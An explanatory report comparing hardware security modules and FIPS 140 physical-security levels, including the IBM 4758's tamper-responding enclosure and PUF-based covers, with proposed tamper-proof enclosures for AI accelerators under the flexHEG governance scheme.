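# Hardware security modules and FIPS 140 physical security as a precedent for AI chip enclosures

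## What is a hardware security module, and why compare it with an AI chip enclosure?

A hardware security module (HSM) is a dedicated device that stores cryptographic keys and uses them without letting them out. A cryptographic key is a secret number that a computer uses to encrypt data or sign messages, and anyone with a copy can use it just as its rightful holder can. Banks use HSMs to hold the keys that protect customers' PINs, and certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites, use them to hold their signing keys. The better models sit inside an enclosure, a physical barrier fitted with sensors, and erase their keys when the sensors detect an attempt to get in.

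Researchers in AI governance have proposed a similar enclosure for AI accelerators, the chips used to train and run AI models. The enclosure would let a company or state prove how it uses its chips, or would hold it to a promise about them, even though the chips are in its own building. HSMs are the obvious precedent because companies have sold them for decades and accredited laboratories test them. But HSMs are small devices, and most of their owners want the protection to work, so the comparison needs some care.

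### Checking a PIN without revealing the key

*Cryptographic processors* (Anderson, Bond and colleagues, 2005) traces the wide civilian use of cryptography to the cash machine. In the system IBM developed in the 1970s, a bank used a secret key, called the PIN derivation key, to compute each customer's PIN from the account number. Anyone with that key and a list of account numbers could work out every customer's PIN.

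In a simplified PIN check, the customer types the digits at the cash machine, and the keypad, which often contains a low-cost HSM of its own, encrypts them. The network carries the encrypted digits to the bank, where an ordinary computer sends them to the bank's HSM with the account number. The HSM decrypts the digits, computes the correct PIN from the account number, compares the two and returns a yes or a no. The ordinary computer never holds the key or the readable PIN.

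The HSM also restricts which operations anyone can request. A bank might allow its computers to verify PINs but not to generate them for new accounts, and the designers must ensure that a dishonest employee cannot collect the PIN for each account. Certificate authorities use HSMs similarly. The signing key stays inside the device, which can require two people to approve any use of the most valuable keys. IBM says its latest model, the 4770, can perform more than 23,000 PIN conversions a second, so even a large bank presumably needs few HSMs.

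### People who can touch the machine

Encryption offers little protection against someone with physical access to the computer that performs it. Smith, Palmer and Weingart point out in *Using a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor* (1998) that an attacker can quickly clip diagnostic equipment onto a circuit board and record the keys as they travel from main memory to the encryption chip. The attacker can also restart the machine with different software, or take it away and work on it in private.

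The people with the best opportunity to tamper with a module are often those the organisation has let in. Anderson (2020) recounts in *Tamper Resistance* that banks adopted separate hardware for PINs because they expected commercial operating systems to remain too weak to keep PINs from the banks' own staff. Anderson singles out the maintenance engineer as the difficult opponent, since an engineer could disable the sensors on one visit and extract the keys on the next. The Walker family sold US Navy keys and cipher machine designs to the Soviet Union for over twenty years. According to Anderson and colleagues, this convinced the US National Security Agency that its cipher machines should resist dishonest insiders as well as capture by an enemy.

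Prepaid electricity is a closer parallel to AI chips. A student union or village shop sells credit from a vending machine, whose HSM stores the secret key of every local meter and counts how much electricity the shop has sold. Once the shop reaches its credit limit, the machine stops until the distributor sends an encrypted message to reload it. If the shopkeeper tampers with the counter, the HSM should erase its keys, which leaves the machine unable to sell anything. The shopkeeper has possession of the device and also the most to gain from opening it. A state that had accepted limits on its own AI chips would be in the same position, with far greater means.

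### Tamper resistance, tamper evidence and tamper response

Engineers use three terms for what an enclosure can do about an intruder, and the AI proposals depend on the differences between them. Tamper resistance means that the enclosure takes time and skill to get through, because it has a hard case or a block of epoxy around the circuits. Many encryption cards sold in the 1990s had only tamper resistance. Smith and colleagues report that these cards were hard to pry open but did not erase sensitive data if someone succeeded.

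Tamper-evident features leave visible or measurable traces of an intrusion for an inspector to find later. Couriers once carried paper keys in "tattle-tale containers" so that tampering would show. These traces do not stop a theft, and Smith and colleagues warn that tamper evidence has little value without a well-planned audit policy.

Tamper response is an automatic action that the device takes when it detects an intrusion. In an HSM, the action is usually zeroization, the erasure of secret keys so that nobody can recover them. Early HSMs ran the key memory's power supply through switches on the lid, so opening the lid cut the power and erased the keys. Later devices surround the electronics with a tamper mesh, a fine pattern of conductors whose electrical properties change when someone cuts or drills it.

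Automatic erasure has drawbacks. The sensors need power for as long as the device holds secrets, including in storage and in transit, and a device that erases its secrets at every sign of attack will sometimes erase them when there is no attack. Smith and colleagues, who worked on one of the best-known HSMs at IBM, acknowledge that low temperatures, x-rays or a bungled battery change could each trigger zeroization in their product. They also treat "tamper-proof" hardware as unattainable. An enclosure makes an attack harder, and may make it much harder, but there is no known way to make it impossible.

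Zeroization can also let a distant party check that nobody has broken into a device, and this is the use that matters most for AI. The memory that the device erases on intrusion can hold an attestation key, a secret key with which the device proves that it is genuine and reports its state. The manufacturer vouches for the matching public key when the device leaves the factory. If someone far away receives a message years later with a valid signature from that key, and the enclosure works, the signature shows that the device still has its key and hence that nobody has broken in. Smith and colleagues call such a device a "trusted witness", since a distant party can believe its statements about the data it holds or the computation it has carried out. IBM's current cards still work this way, each with a key pair and certificate inside to show that it is genuine and untampered.

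The reasoning fails if an attacker extracts the key without setting off the sensors. The attacker can then sign false statements from any computer, and they will look like true ones. Smith and Weingart (1998), in *Building a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor*, therefore say the approach requires participants to be able to verify that they are dealing with both an authentic program and "an authentic, untampered device".

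### The family and its descent

HSMs for banks and certificate authorities come as cards that fit into a server or as stand-alone boxes. Many related devices are cheaper. Payment terminals and cash machine keypads protect PINs as customers enter them. Postal meters and stamp vending machines contain cryptographic modules because they in effect print money. The smallest devices are secure chips, such as those in bank cards and phone SIMs, and the Trusted Platform Module, which holds keys for a laptop or server. Protection has tended to rise with price. The typical smart card that Smith and colleagues described in 1998 had 512 bytes of working memory and could not erase its stored secrets while it was unpowered in an attacker's hands.

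The idea of destroying secrets to keep them from being captured is older than electronics. Navies weighted their codebooks so that they would sink when thrown overboard, and some mechanical cipher machines lost their key settings when anyone opened the case. For civilian use, Anderson credits Mikhail Atalla with the idea, in the 1970s, of a black-box module to manage bank PINs. The earliest commercial device Anderson and colleagues could identify was the IBM 3848, a steel cabinet attached to a mainframe, with switches that erased the keys when someone opened it.

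The modern enclosure comes largely from research at IBM. In the mid-1980s, a team there built µABYSS, which had fine wire wound around the electronics and set in epoxy, so that cutting the wire would erase the keys. A prototype called Citadel and a commercial product, the 4753, followed in the early 1990s. The 4753 had a membrane of conductive ink. Meanwhile, university researchers worked out uses for a trustworthy computer inside an untrustworthy one. The IBM 4758, a card with a general-purpose processor inside a tamper-responding enclosure, took up many of their ideas. *Secure Coprocessors Research*, a project page on work done with Carnegie Mellon University and IBM, dates the card's announcement to the summer of 1997.

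The 4758 matters because it passed an outside test. FIPS 140 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules and has four security levels, of which Level 4 is the highest. The government issues a certificate, called a validation, after an accredited laboratory has tested a module against the standard. Smith, Perez and colleagues describe in *Validating a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor* how the 4758 earned the world's first Level 4 certificate. Anderson's group at Cambridge then spent much of 2000 to 2005 attacking the device and never found a way through its hardware, though it found flaws in the banking software that most customers ran on it.

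The line continues with the IBM 4770. *Certificate #4558* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, gives it an overall Level 4 under FIPS 140-2. FIPS 140-3 has since replaced that version of the standard, and *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026) notes that the older certificates moved to historical status on 21 September 2026. Protection is also moving into the chip package itself. In November 2026 AMD introduced programmable chips with a second piece of silicon, fitted with sensors, bonded over the whole back of the main one. *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security* (Sugue, 2026) reports that the chip will not start if someone has tampered with this protective layer or removed it.

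### The AI proposal

The most developed plan for an AI chip enclosure is called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each accelerator, or a group of them, in an enclosure with a "guarantee processor", a small computer that sits between the accelerator and the outside world and monitors what goes in and out. The guarantee processor could sign a statement that, for example, a model took less than a certain amount of computation to train, without disclosing anything else about the model. It could also enforce rules, for instance by blocking the chip if its licence has expired. Opening the enclosure would wipe the private key used to sign the statements and could optionally destroy the accelerator.

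Petrie and colleagues call this enclosure "tamper-proof" and want it to withstand even states, which is more than the IBM engineers were willing to promise for a much smaller device. Petrie and Aarne (2025) are more cautious in the companion volume, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They consider tamper evidence sufficient if the aim is only to verify what a chip has done, provided that nobody could interfere with many chips unnoticed. To guarantee what a chip will do in future, they want a tamper response that permanently disables the accelerator before an intruder can bypass the rules.

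Both the plan and its forerunner draw on existing practice. The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) names a "FIPS 140-style active mesh" as one way to detect intrusion. Petrie and Aarne observe that secure enclosures have defended cryptographic coprocessors for decades and that FIPS 140 certification measures their physical defences. The precedent is narrow at the top, since in April 2025 they counted only four devices with the maximum rating, from two suppliers, IBM and Private Machines. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016), a page the agency keeps up to date, reports over 5,000 validated modules since the programme began, including software as well as hardware.

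### Four points of comparison

How far HSMs support the case for an AI chip enclosure depends on the mechanism, the certification, the scale and cost, and the attacker.

The mechanism has to change in at least two ways for AI chips. First, it has to allow for cooling. An HSM's electronics can sit in a sealed block, but a single Nvidia B200 accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so the protective layer must either conduct heat very well or let air or liquid through. Second, the response to tampering has to do more than erase keys. A thief has little use for an HSM without its keys, but an accelerator that has lost its attestation key can still train a model, which is why Petrie and Aarne discuss destroying the chip with a voltage surge or a layer of reactive material.

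A FIPS 140 certificate covers only the parts inside the cryptographic boundary, which the vendor defines and the tester checks. The standard concerns devices that guard keys and perform cryptography, so a laboratory applying it would not establish whether a guarantee processor observes everything that an accelerator computes. Petrie and Aarne suggest only that "a similar certification process" might work for that processor.

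Scale and cost limit how good the protection can be. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would tolerate an extra cost of about 1 or 2 per cent in typical conditions, 5 per cent if regulation required it, and perhaps 20 per cent with high-level political support. Repairs are also harder than for HSMs. When an engineer opened an early HSM, the bank's staff reloaded the keys afterwards, but a false alarm in an enclosure built to destroy its contents would ruin an expensive accelerator.

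Attackers may be the hardest part of the comparison. IBM used to sort them into clever outsiders, knowledgeable insiders and funded organisations, and it designed the 4758 to stop the third group. Anderson considers the scheme dated because outsiders can now rent equipment that only such organisations once owned. A state that owned the chips would have the equipment, the staff and as many samples as it was willing to destroy. Petrie and Aarne know of no public break of the current Level 4 devices, but they think state attackers could probably defeat the best enclosures available today. They find it difficult to estimate how much it would cost to open each additional device after the first.

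## How does a tamper-responding enclosure work?

The IBM 4758 is a good first example because its designers published how they built it. The card's sealed package held a 486 processor, 4 megabytes of working memory, 2 megabytes of flash storage and separate chips for encryption (Weingart, 1999, *The IBM 4758 Secure Cryptographic Coprocessor*). According to *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures* (2018), designers enclose a whole circuit board because many chips have little built-in protection, since strong protection inside each chip is slow and expensive to develop.

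### Through the layers of the IBM 4758

Someone cutting into the package would go through a metal shield, a block of resin called potting, a membrane containing the tamper mesh, and an inner cover before reaching the electronics.

The shield is solid aluminium, connected to ground, and does not detect tampering. It keeps outside interference away from the circuits and weakens the radio signals they give off, which an eavesdropper might use to work out what the processor is doing.

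Potting was once the main defence. The University of Cambridge's *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758* reports that someone left alone for a few minutes with an older, epoxy-filled device could scrape away the epoxy with a knife and probe the wires leading to the processor. Recording a single bit of the traffic during an encryption could be enough to reveal the key. In the 4758, the potting mostly protects the membrane beneath it.

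The membrane is a urethane sheet containing four overlapping zig-zag patterns of conductor. Smith and Weingart chose a nonmetallic conductor that closely resembles both the sheet and the potting, which makes the lines hard to find and makes it nearly impossible to get through the potting without damaging them. IBM folded the sheet around the package like gift wrap, leaving no side open. An attacker who gets past one layer has to repeat the same unpromising work on the next, while the outer layers may still be live.

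*Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, 2019) examines the envelope used in IBM's later cards, which was made by Gore. The lines on the envelope's most sensitive layer are at most 0.3 millimetres apart. Their layout also varies between devices, so an attacker who has mapped the lines in one card cannot simply reuse the map on another. This gives some protection against a class break, an attack that, once developed, works cheaply against every unit of a design.

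The membrane encloses the sensors, a small static memory that holds the keys, and the circuit that monitors the membrane. A battery powers these parts when the computer is off.

### From a cut conductor to an empty memory

When an attacker drills into an unplugged 4758, the drill cuts a conductor, presses two layers together, or scrapes a line so that it conducts less well. The monitoring circuit can detect any of these changes and responds without waiting for the processor.

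When the monitoring circuit detects tampering, it connects the memory's power supply to ground, which engineers call crowbarring. Static memory keeps its contents only while it has power, so grounding the supply normally wipes every bit at once. At the same moment, the circuit puts the memory's data, address and control lines into a high-impedance state, in which almost no current can pass through them. Otherwise, current could leak in through those lines and keep the memory powered. The circuit also holds the rest of the card in reset, so the processor cannot run.

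Smith and Weingart preferred grounding to having the processor overwrite the keys with zeros, because grounding is simple and does not depend on the processor. Overwriting requires a working processor with enough time to finish, and someone who has just drilled into the package may have damaged the processor. Dyer, Lindemann and colleagues (2001), in *Building the IBM 4758 Secure Coprocessor*, also judged a software response unreliable and too slow.

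Grounding does not erase flash storage, which keeps its contents without power. Erasing flash requires power, and Dyer and colleagues point out that no device can guarantee having enough of it during an attack. The card therefore encrypts any secrets it keeps in flash and stores the key in the static memory. In the follow-on card, the Model 2, that memory held only 32 kilobytes, but wiping it made all the encrypted data unreadable.

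The hardware may still work after tampering. Dyer and colleagues note that a damaged 4758 might run the same application software, although it could no longer prove that it was genuine.

### Cold, radiation and imprinting

Crowbarring relies on the memory losing its contents quickly, which an attacker can try to prevent. According to the University of Cambridge, memory chilled below -20°C can hold its contents for many minutes, long enough to cut through the outer layers. Smith and Weingart warn that cold memory can keep its data even with its power connection shorted to ground. An attacker could therefore freeze the card, break in, set off the alarm and still read the keys. A sensor in the 4758 triggers erasure when the temperature falls below a preset level, while the memory is still warm enough to lose its data. Ionizing radiation, such as x-rays, can also make memory retain its data,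 so the card has a radiation sensor too.

Imprinting is a slower problem that arises from normal use. A memory cell that holds the same bit for a very long time can retain a trace of it after losing power. A sensor cannot prevent this, so IBM's software periodically inverts the stored data to keep any cell from holding the same value for years. The Cambridge account compares this to a screen saver, which stops a fixed image from burning into a display.

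An attacker might also use unusual conditions to make a processor misbehave and get past a security check. Environmental failure protection is circuitry that shuts a device down or erases its keys when temperature or voltage leaves the safe range. According to Weingart, and to Smith and Weingart, the 4758's response depends on how dangerous the condition is.

| Condition | Response |
|---|---|
| Supply voltage too low for the processor | Hold in reset until the voltage recovers |
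| Supply voltage above the upper limit | Erase the keys |
| Battery low | Give a warning |
| Battery failed | Erase the keys |
| Temperature above the operating limit but within the storage limit | Hold in reset |
| Temperature above the storage limit | Erase the keys |
| Temperature below the preset minimum | Erase the keys |
| Significant ionizing radiation | Erase the keys |

Supply voltage drops every time someone switches the computer off, so the card cannot treat low voltage as an attack. Extreme cold can also have an innocent cause, but the card has to erase its keys anyway, because waiting might leave it unable to erase them.

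All of this has to work when the card is unplugged, since an attacker would otherwise unplug it first. Weingart notes that the team had to do everything "on a battery budget". The protection also has to start at the factory. IBM generated each card's first keys as the last step of manufacturing, because Smith and Weingart feared that someone could modify a card in transit and reassemble it well enough to fool trained analysts. The card was already armed when it shipped, so a cold cargo hold could wipe it. Immler and colleagues report that such devices typically travel by priority shipping, in insulated boxes with gel packs.

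A card that has wiped itself by mistake is very hard to put back into service, because its keys were the only reliable evidence that nobody had modified it. A skilled attacker could build a replica that looked identical. Smith and Weingart call the problem "basically unsolvable". They designed a procedure to revive such cards, with a new certificate that could include a warning about the card's history, but IBM's support team decided not to offer it. If an AI accelerator wiped itself by mistake, its owner would have to scrap a working chip or persuade an inspector that the alarm had been false.

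### The cable through the barrier

Power and data still have to pass through the enclosure. A standard connector would leave a hole in the membrane, so IBM ran a thin flexible cable out between the membrane's folds. The card's internal wiring is separate from the host computer's, and the host can reach only the interface the designers provided.

The cable can also leak information. A processor's power consumption varies with the calculation, so an attacker who measures the supply closely may be able to work out a key. The 4758 has a low-pass filter on the supply to smooth out the rapid variations. The time a card takes to reply can also reveal information about a key. IBM's security policy for the Model 2 (2000) describes a new arithmetic unit that takes the same time whatever numbers it is working on.

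An attacker may also be able to make a processor skip a step by adding or dropping pulses in the clock signal that paces it. To prevent this, the 4758 generates its clock signals internally and monitors its supply voltage.

This part of the design would be harder for an AI accelerator. The 4758 exchanged data with its host at up to 132 megabytes a second, a tiny fraction of what a modern accelerator needs, and it used a modest amount of power. Even so, Dyer and colleagues found that the sealed package made heat difficult to remove, which limited the speed of the components inside.

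### A mesh or a switch on the cover

IBM also sold a less protected version of the 4758, the Model 23, which helps show what the mesh contributes. The Model 23 used the same follow-on hardware as the Model 2, but its response circuit relied mainly on a contact under the cover instead of a conductive mesh. IBM (2000) describes the two models' protection circuitry as nearly identical. IBM intended the Model 23 to reach Level 3 for physical security in the FIPS 140 test and Level 4 in every other applicable area.

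IBM writes that the Model 2 card erases its secrets when the circuit detects "physical penetrations". For the Model 23, it writes only that "many" penetrations will trigger the contact. Lifting the cover should trigger it, but someone could presumably drill a narrow hole in the right place without disturbing it. Both triggers erase the keys in the same way, so the difficult part of the enclosure is the sensing surface, which has to cover every direction of approach. According to Weingart's slides, IBM's older membranes were either not good enough or not manufacturable, and the new one had manufacturing issues too.

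HP's Atalla module combined the two approaches. Immler and colleagues found two covers clamped against the circuit board, so that prying them apart released the pressure and opened several electrical contacts. The covers also contained a mesh, but it was a single loop with lines a millimetre wide and a millimetre apart. The module used ten batteries, eight of them on an expansion card.

### Deriving the key from the cover

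Batteries add weight, narrow the range of temperatures a device can tolerate and prevent long storage. If the battery runs out, the keys are lost and nobody can be sure that the device is intact. To avoid these problems, researchers have built enclosures that contain a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit that derives a key from manufacturing variations, so that physical damage destroys the key. The device measures its cover and derives the key again each time it starts, so it does not store the key while it is switched off.

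*B-TREPID* (Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, 2018) presented an envelope of this kind, and a 2019 study by Immler and colleagues extended the idea to covers made with ordinary flexible circuit board technology. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues, 2022) gives the envelope's size as 18.5 by 9 centimetres and its thickness as about 0.3 millimetres. The envelope wraps around the casing of the protected board and has two layers of 16 copper electrodes each, separated by an insulating film. The electrodes are 0.1 millimetres wide and 0.1 millimetres apart.

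Each of the 16 electrodes in one layer crosses all 16 in the other, forming 256 pairs. Each pair acts as a capacitor, a component that stores electric charge, and its capacitance depends on the exact width, roughness and spacing of the copper. The manufacturer cannot control these details perfectly, so every cover is slightly different. In the 2019 covers, a pair had a capacitance of roughly 50 picofarads, and the useful variation was less than 0.3 per cent of that.

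To isolate such a small variation, the circuit compares neighbouring pairs. It applies a voltage that alternates with amplitude *V* and angular frequency *ω* to one electrode and the exact opposite voltage to the electrode beside it. It then measures the current at an electrode that crosses both. If the two capacitances are *C₁* and *C₂*, the size of the current is

*I* = *ωV* |*C₁* − *C₂*|

The part common to the two capacitances cancels, and the direction of the current shows which is larger. Each measurement uses two of the 256 pairs, so the cover yields 128 values.

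The values are never exactly the same twice, because of electrical noise and changes in temperature, whereas a cryptographic key has to be exactly right. Garb and colleagues deal with this as follows. At the factory, the device rounds each value to one of a fixed set of levels, which gives a string of symbols *X*. It also generates a random secret *S*, from which it will obtain its other keys, and expands *S* into a longer string *C* using an error-correcting code. It then stores only the combination

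*W* = *C* ⊕ *X*

where ⊕ is an operation that cancels itself when applied twice. When the device next starts, it measures the cover again, obtains a slightly different string *X′*, and computes

*W* ⊕ *X′* = *C* ⊕ (*X* ⊕ *X′*)

If the cover has hardly changed, *X* ⊕ *X′* is nearly all zeros, and the result is *C* with a few errors. The code corrects the errors and recovers *S*, which the device uses to decrypt its other keys. If someone has damaged the cover, the result has too many errors to correct, so decryption fails and the device raises an alarm.

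### What drilling does to the key

Immler and colleagues measured 115 of the flexible covers and drilled into several of them with a rotary hand tool. They assumed that an attacker would need a hole at least 0.3 millimetres across, because thinner drills are too short and the shafts of long probing needles are too thick. A hole that size is certain to cut at least one electrode in each layer.

Each electrode contributes to many of the 128 values, so the team estimates that a single hole changes at least 23 of them beyond recognition. Each value contributes at least 3.46 bits of unpredictability to the key, so the attacker would have to guess about 80 bits, or about a million billion billion combinations. Actual holes often did more damage. One near the beginning of an electrode shifted 127 of the 128 values, and another in the middle of an electrode shifted 47.

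The enclosure gave less protection when the team repaired the damage after drilling. They drilled a 5-millimetre hole, large enough to hold a probe over a chip, and reconnected the cut electrodes with very thin copper wire. Eighteen values were still wrong, equivalent to 62 bits, and the team did not consider that many guesses computationally infeasible. They did part of this repair from the inside before fitting the cover, which made it easier. In another test, they repaired a 0.3-millimetre hole and only eight values remained wrong. By the same arithmetic, that is about 28 bits, or roughly 200 million combinations, which an ordinary computer could try quickly. The attacker would still have to obtain all the other measurements through the hole.

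In both repair tests, a separate measurement of the capacitances themselves, rather than their differences, showed changes large enough to raise the alarm. But this alarm needs a working detection circuit, which an attacker could try to disable, while the loss of the key doesn't depend on that circuit. The team also had to turn off a simpler check for broken electrodes to run the drilling tests.

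The team X-rayed the mesh through the copper shield in two and three dimensions, but the images showed only a regular pattern, from which an attacker could not estimate the values.

These tests support a fairly modest claim, because the designers attacked their own cover within limits they set themselves and aimed for protection comparable to FIPS 140-2 Level 3. They did not test removing the cover, which they considered impractical. Garb and colleagues note that lasers can make holes a few tens of micrometres wide, narrow enough to need other countermeasures, though the casing and potting would make it hard to do anything useful through them.

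### Heat, error correction and speed

Error correction introduces a weakness, because a code that corrects changes caused by heat may also correct changes caused by drilling. Garb and colleagues compared the effects of heat and drilling using the measurements from the 2019 covers. The device rounds its values to levels 500 units apart. Warming a cover from 20°C to 60°C moved most values by up to 700 units and a few by as much as 1,500, so heat alone can push a value into the wrong level. Drilling spread the values considerably more than heat did, but either could have caused a change in a single value.

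They use a code that works at the error rate heat produces and fails at the higher rate drilling produces. In simulations based on the measured covers, the code recovered a 306-bit secret for the legitimate device and left an attacker who had drilled through the cover with 100 bits to guess. The margin depends on the temperature range. They tested from -20°C to 60°C and note that a wider range would distort the readings further. An AI accelerator that heats up and cools down with its workload could be awkward to put inside such a cover, unless the cover stays at a steadier temperature than the chip.

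Measuring the cover is also slow. Immler and colleagues needed about 38 milliseconds to measure the whole cover once, and 384 milliseconds at start-up, when the device averages ten readings to reduce noise. Petrie and Aarne think generating a key from a PUF might take seconds. The delay does not matter while the device is off, because it holds no readable key. Once the device is running, however, its decrypted keys are in ordinary memory, and an intruder could reach them before the device next tried to derive its key from the cover.

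A PUF enclosure therefore also needs a conventional tamper response, at least while it is switched on. Petrie and Aarne suggest pairing it with sensors that react in about a millisecond. The 2019 design alternates between a quick check for cut or shorted electrodes and a slower measurement of the capacitances, and it erases the keys in memory if either shows a problem. The monitoring circuit also sends the protected computer a continuous "heartbeat" signal. If an attacker destroys the monitor in one blow, the signal stops and the computer treats that as an alarm. Petrie and Aarne would spread the detection over many independent sensors, each able to trigger the response, so that an attacker could not disable it by destroying a single part.

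Garb and colleagues described their work in 2022 as a step towards commercial use. *FORTRESS*, another research design, combines a PUF envelope with a complete security module. PUF envelopes are attractive for AI chips because a chip could sit in a warehouse for years without a battery and still lose its attestation key if someone cut into it. But an enclosure without power cannot set off a voltage surge or ignite a reactive layer. To disable the accelerator as well as its key, the enclosure still needs a live sensor and stored energy at all times, as the 4758 did.

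## What does a FIPS 140 level say about the enclosure?

A bank relies on an HSM's FIPS 140 level to judge how good the enclosure is, because cutting into the enclosure to test it would make the HSM unusable. Proposals for AI chip enclosures rely on the same rating when they cite HSMs as evidence that strong enclosures exist.

### What each level requires

AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024), a guide for companies that build one of its chips into their own products, summarises the physical requirements of FIPS 140-3, the current version. Each level adds to the one below it.

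| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | Production-grade parts with a standard protective coating | Also hides critical internal details from view | Also a strong or hard enclosure that resists probing through openings | As Level 3 |
| Seals | No requirement | Tamper-evident seals or similar features | Any seals must be individually identifiable, for instance by number | As Level 3 |
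| Covers and doors | No requirement | Tamper evidence | Must detect opening and erase unprotected keys at once | As Level 3 |
| Detection across the whole enclosure | No requirement | No requirement | No requirement | Required, with erasure |
| Abnormal temperature and voltage | No requirement | No requirement | Environmental failure protection or testing | Environmental failure protection |
| Fault induction | No requirement | No requirement | No requirement | Protection required |

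Environmental failure testing is the alternative to building in protective circuits. The laboratory pushes the module outside its normal temperature and voltage range and checks that it stays secure. Fault induction means deliberately disturbing a device so that it malfunctions in a way an attacker can use.

For an enclosure, the largest step is from Level 3 to Level 4. A Level 3 module has to respond when someone opens a cover or door, but it doesn't have to detect a drill through the wall. At Level 4, the whole enclosure has to detect intrusion. This is why IBM aimed for only Level 3 physical security with the 4758 Model 23, which has a contact under its cover.

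Smith and colleagues, who took the original 4758 through its validation, thought the gap between Levels 3 and 4 was too wide. Under the first version of the standard, a block of potting could be enough for Level 3, while Level 4 might be too difficult and costly for applications of low to moderate value. They proposed a "Level 3½" for envelopes that detect only holes 10 to 100 times as large as those a Level 4 envelope must detect. Such an enclosure might be what a maker of AI accelerators could afford, but FIPS 140-3 has no intermediate level, so the enclosure would get the same physical rating as a hard box with a switch on the lid.

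A Level 1 FIPS 140 certificate is not evidence of tamper response, because a module can earn one with ordinary commercial construction. NIST's list of active certificates has included Nvidia's H100, an AI accelerator, since 28 July 2026, but the list does not show levels.

### The overall level and the physical level

Physical security is one of eleven areas FIPS 140 covers. Others include authentication, self-tests and key management. A module gets a rating in each area that applies to it, and its overall level is the lowest of these ratings. If an area's rating differs from the overall level, NIST (2025) lists it separately in the module's entry.

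A hardware module rated Level 4 overall must therefore have a Level 4 enclosure, but a module with a lower overall level may have one too. A module whose enclosure detected every intrusion would still be Level 3 overall if it met only Level 3 for authentication. NIST's list includes examples at lower levels, such as several Apple modules with "SL2/PHY3" in their names, which appears to mean Level 2 overall and Level 3 for physical security.

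Entrust's *What Is FIPS 140-3?* (2026), a guide from a company that sells HSMs, cites advice from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security that the ratings in individual areas may matter more to a buyer than the overall level. For an AI chip enclosure, the relevant rating is the one for physical security. An enclosure could merit Level 4 in that area even if the guarantee processor inside it fell short in another, although a weakness in the processor might still let someone evade the rules.

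### Who tests, and who draws the boundary

NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security jointly run the Cryptographic Module Validation Program, which issues the certificates. Vendors have independent accredited laboratories test their modules, according to NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), the text of FIPS 140-3. The laboratory sends its report to the programme, which reviews it and decides whether to issue a validation. Only "validated" means that a laboratory has tested the product and the two governments have reviewed the result. A company can call its product "compliant" without either step, as Smith and colleagues point out.

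The review can take more than a year. *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, a page on the certificate-tracking website sec-certs, shows that Private Machines' ENFORCER R2 module was already waiting for review on 7 September 2025. NIST's list dates its certificate to 9 November 2026, fourteen months later. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, which would leave little time for such a wait. Later versions of a product can go faster because, under the rules that Smith and colleagues describe, a vendor that builds on a validated module can return to the same laboratory and avoid repeating some of the tests and documents. That would help with accelerators, whose designs change often.

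The vendor decides where the cryptographic boundary runs. *FIPS 140-3 Derived Test Requirements (DTR)* (Schaffer, 2020) requires the vendor to supply a diagram showing the boundary, the major components and the connections between them, with a label on each connection for the type of information it carries. The laboratory's tester must then verify that the diagram is complete and that the vendor has identified the code each processor runs.

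A boundary can enclose a whole cabinet or a small part of one chip. NIST's list includes a certificate for a security subsystem within the controller chip of a Micron storage drive. An accelerator maker could therefore obtain a high rating for an enclosure around a key store while leaving the accelerator outside it, unprotected. Anyone relying on the certificate would need to check where the boundary runs as well as the level.

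Certificates also come with conditions. The one for the IBM 4770 applies only "when operated in FIPS mode", according to NIST's entry for the card. The standard makes the operator responsible for ensuring that a module's security is sufficient. A bank has good reason to set up its HSM correctly, but a state that wanted to escape limits on its chips would look for a configuration outside the tested conditions. An AI enclosure would therefore have to make such configurations impossible.

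### The first Level 4 validation

The IBM 4758 earned its Level 4 certificate under FIPS 140-1, the original version of the standard. It was the first device to reach that level, so Smith and colleagues treated the validation partly as an experiment to see how much work it would take.

The hardest question was how large a hole someone could make in the package without triggering the sensors. FIPS 140-1 required a Level 4 module to detect any physical penetration. A module that met this requirement literally would be impossible to build or test, because a fine enough hole will miss every conductor in a mesh. What counts as fine also depends on the available tools. IBM, the laboratory and NIST negotiated a specification based on the best drilling and probing technology of the time, and IBM designed the barrier to meet it.

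Smith and colleagues do not give the agreed hole size. They recommended that the next version of the standard state a fixed limit for the largest undetected hole and any special conditions, such as whether the drill or probe conducts electricity. Without a stated limit, two Level 4 certificates could be based on different negotiated limits, and an outsider could not tell.

FIPS 140-1 let a Level 4 vendor deal with extreme temperatures and voltages either by adding protective circuits or by submitting the module to exhaustive environmental failure testing. The team found that testing was not feasible for the 4758 and judged that it would probably be impractical for any device with more than one complex component. It therefore built the sensors and reset circuits described in the previous section, and then had to prove to the laboratory that they worked. FIPS 140-3 now requires protective circuits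 at Level 4. Designers of an AI accelerator package would almost certainly need them even if testing were still allowed, because the package combines large processors with stacks of memory.

Other requirements had little to do with the enclosure. IBM added a serial port so that the card could load unencrypted keys without using the shared connection to the host computer, although the card's security architecture did not need this. Circuit designers had to add components so that bypassing the encryption would take two independent hardware actions.

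The documents for the validation came to nearly 1,000 pages. Much of the effort went into the software, for which Level 4 required a formal mathematical model and a proof that the model was secure. The team described how the control software behaves, stated the security properties it should preserve, and used the theorem prover ACL2 to check that it preserves them. The model had to cover power failures, hardware failures and the tamper response, any of which could interrupt the software at any point. The proof succeeded, and the team found many places where the software made unnecessary checks. Smith and colleagues judged this part alone to be longer and more complex than two doctoral theses.

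The team lost about a month on tests of the card's cryptographic algorithms, partly because of typing errors in the format of the test data.

A design that passes laboratory testing also has to be manufactured. Smith and colleagues report that learning to manufacture the secure package was at least as complex as designing it. Makers of accelerator enclosures would face the same problem, but they would have to produce a more complicated package in much larger numbers.

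### What the tests leave out

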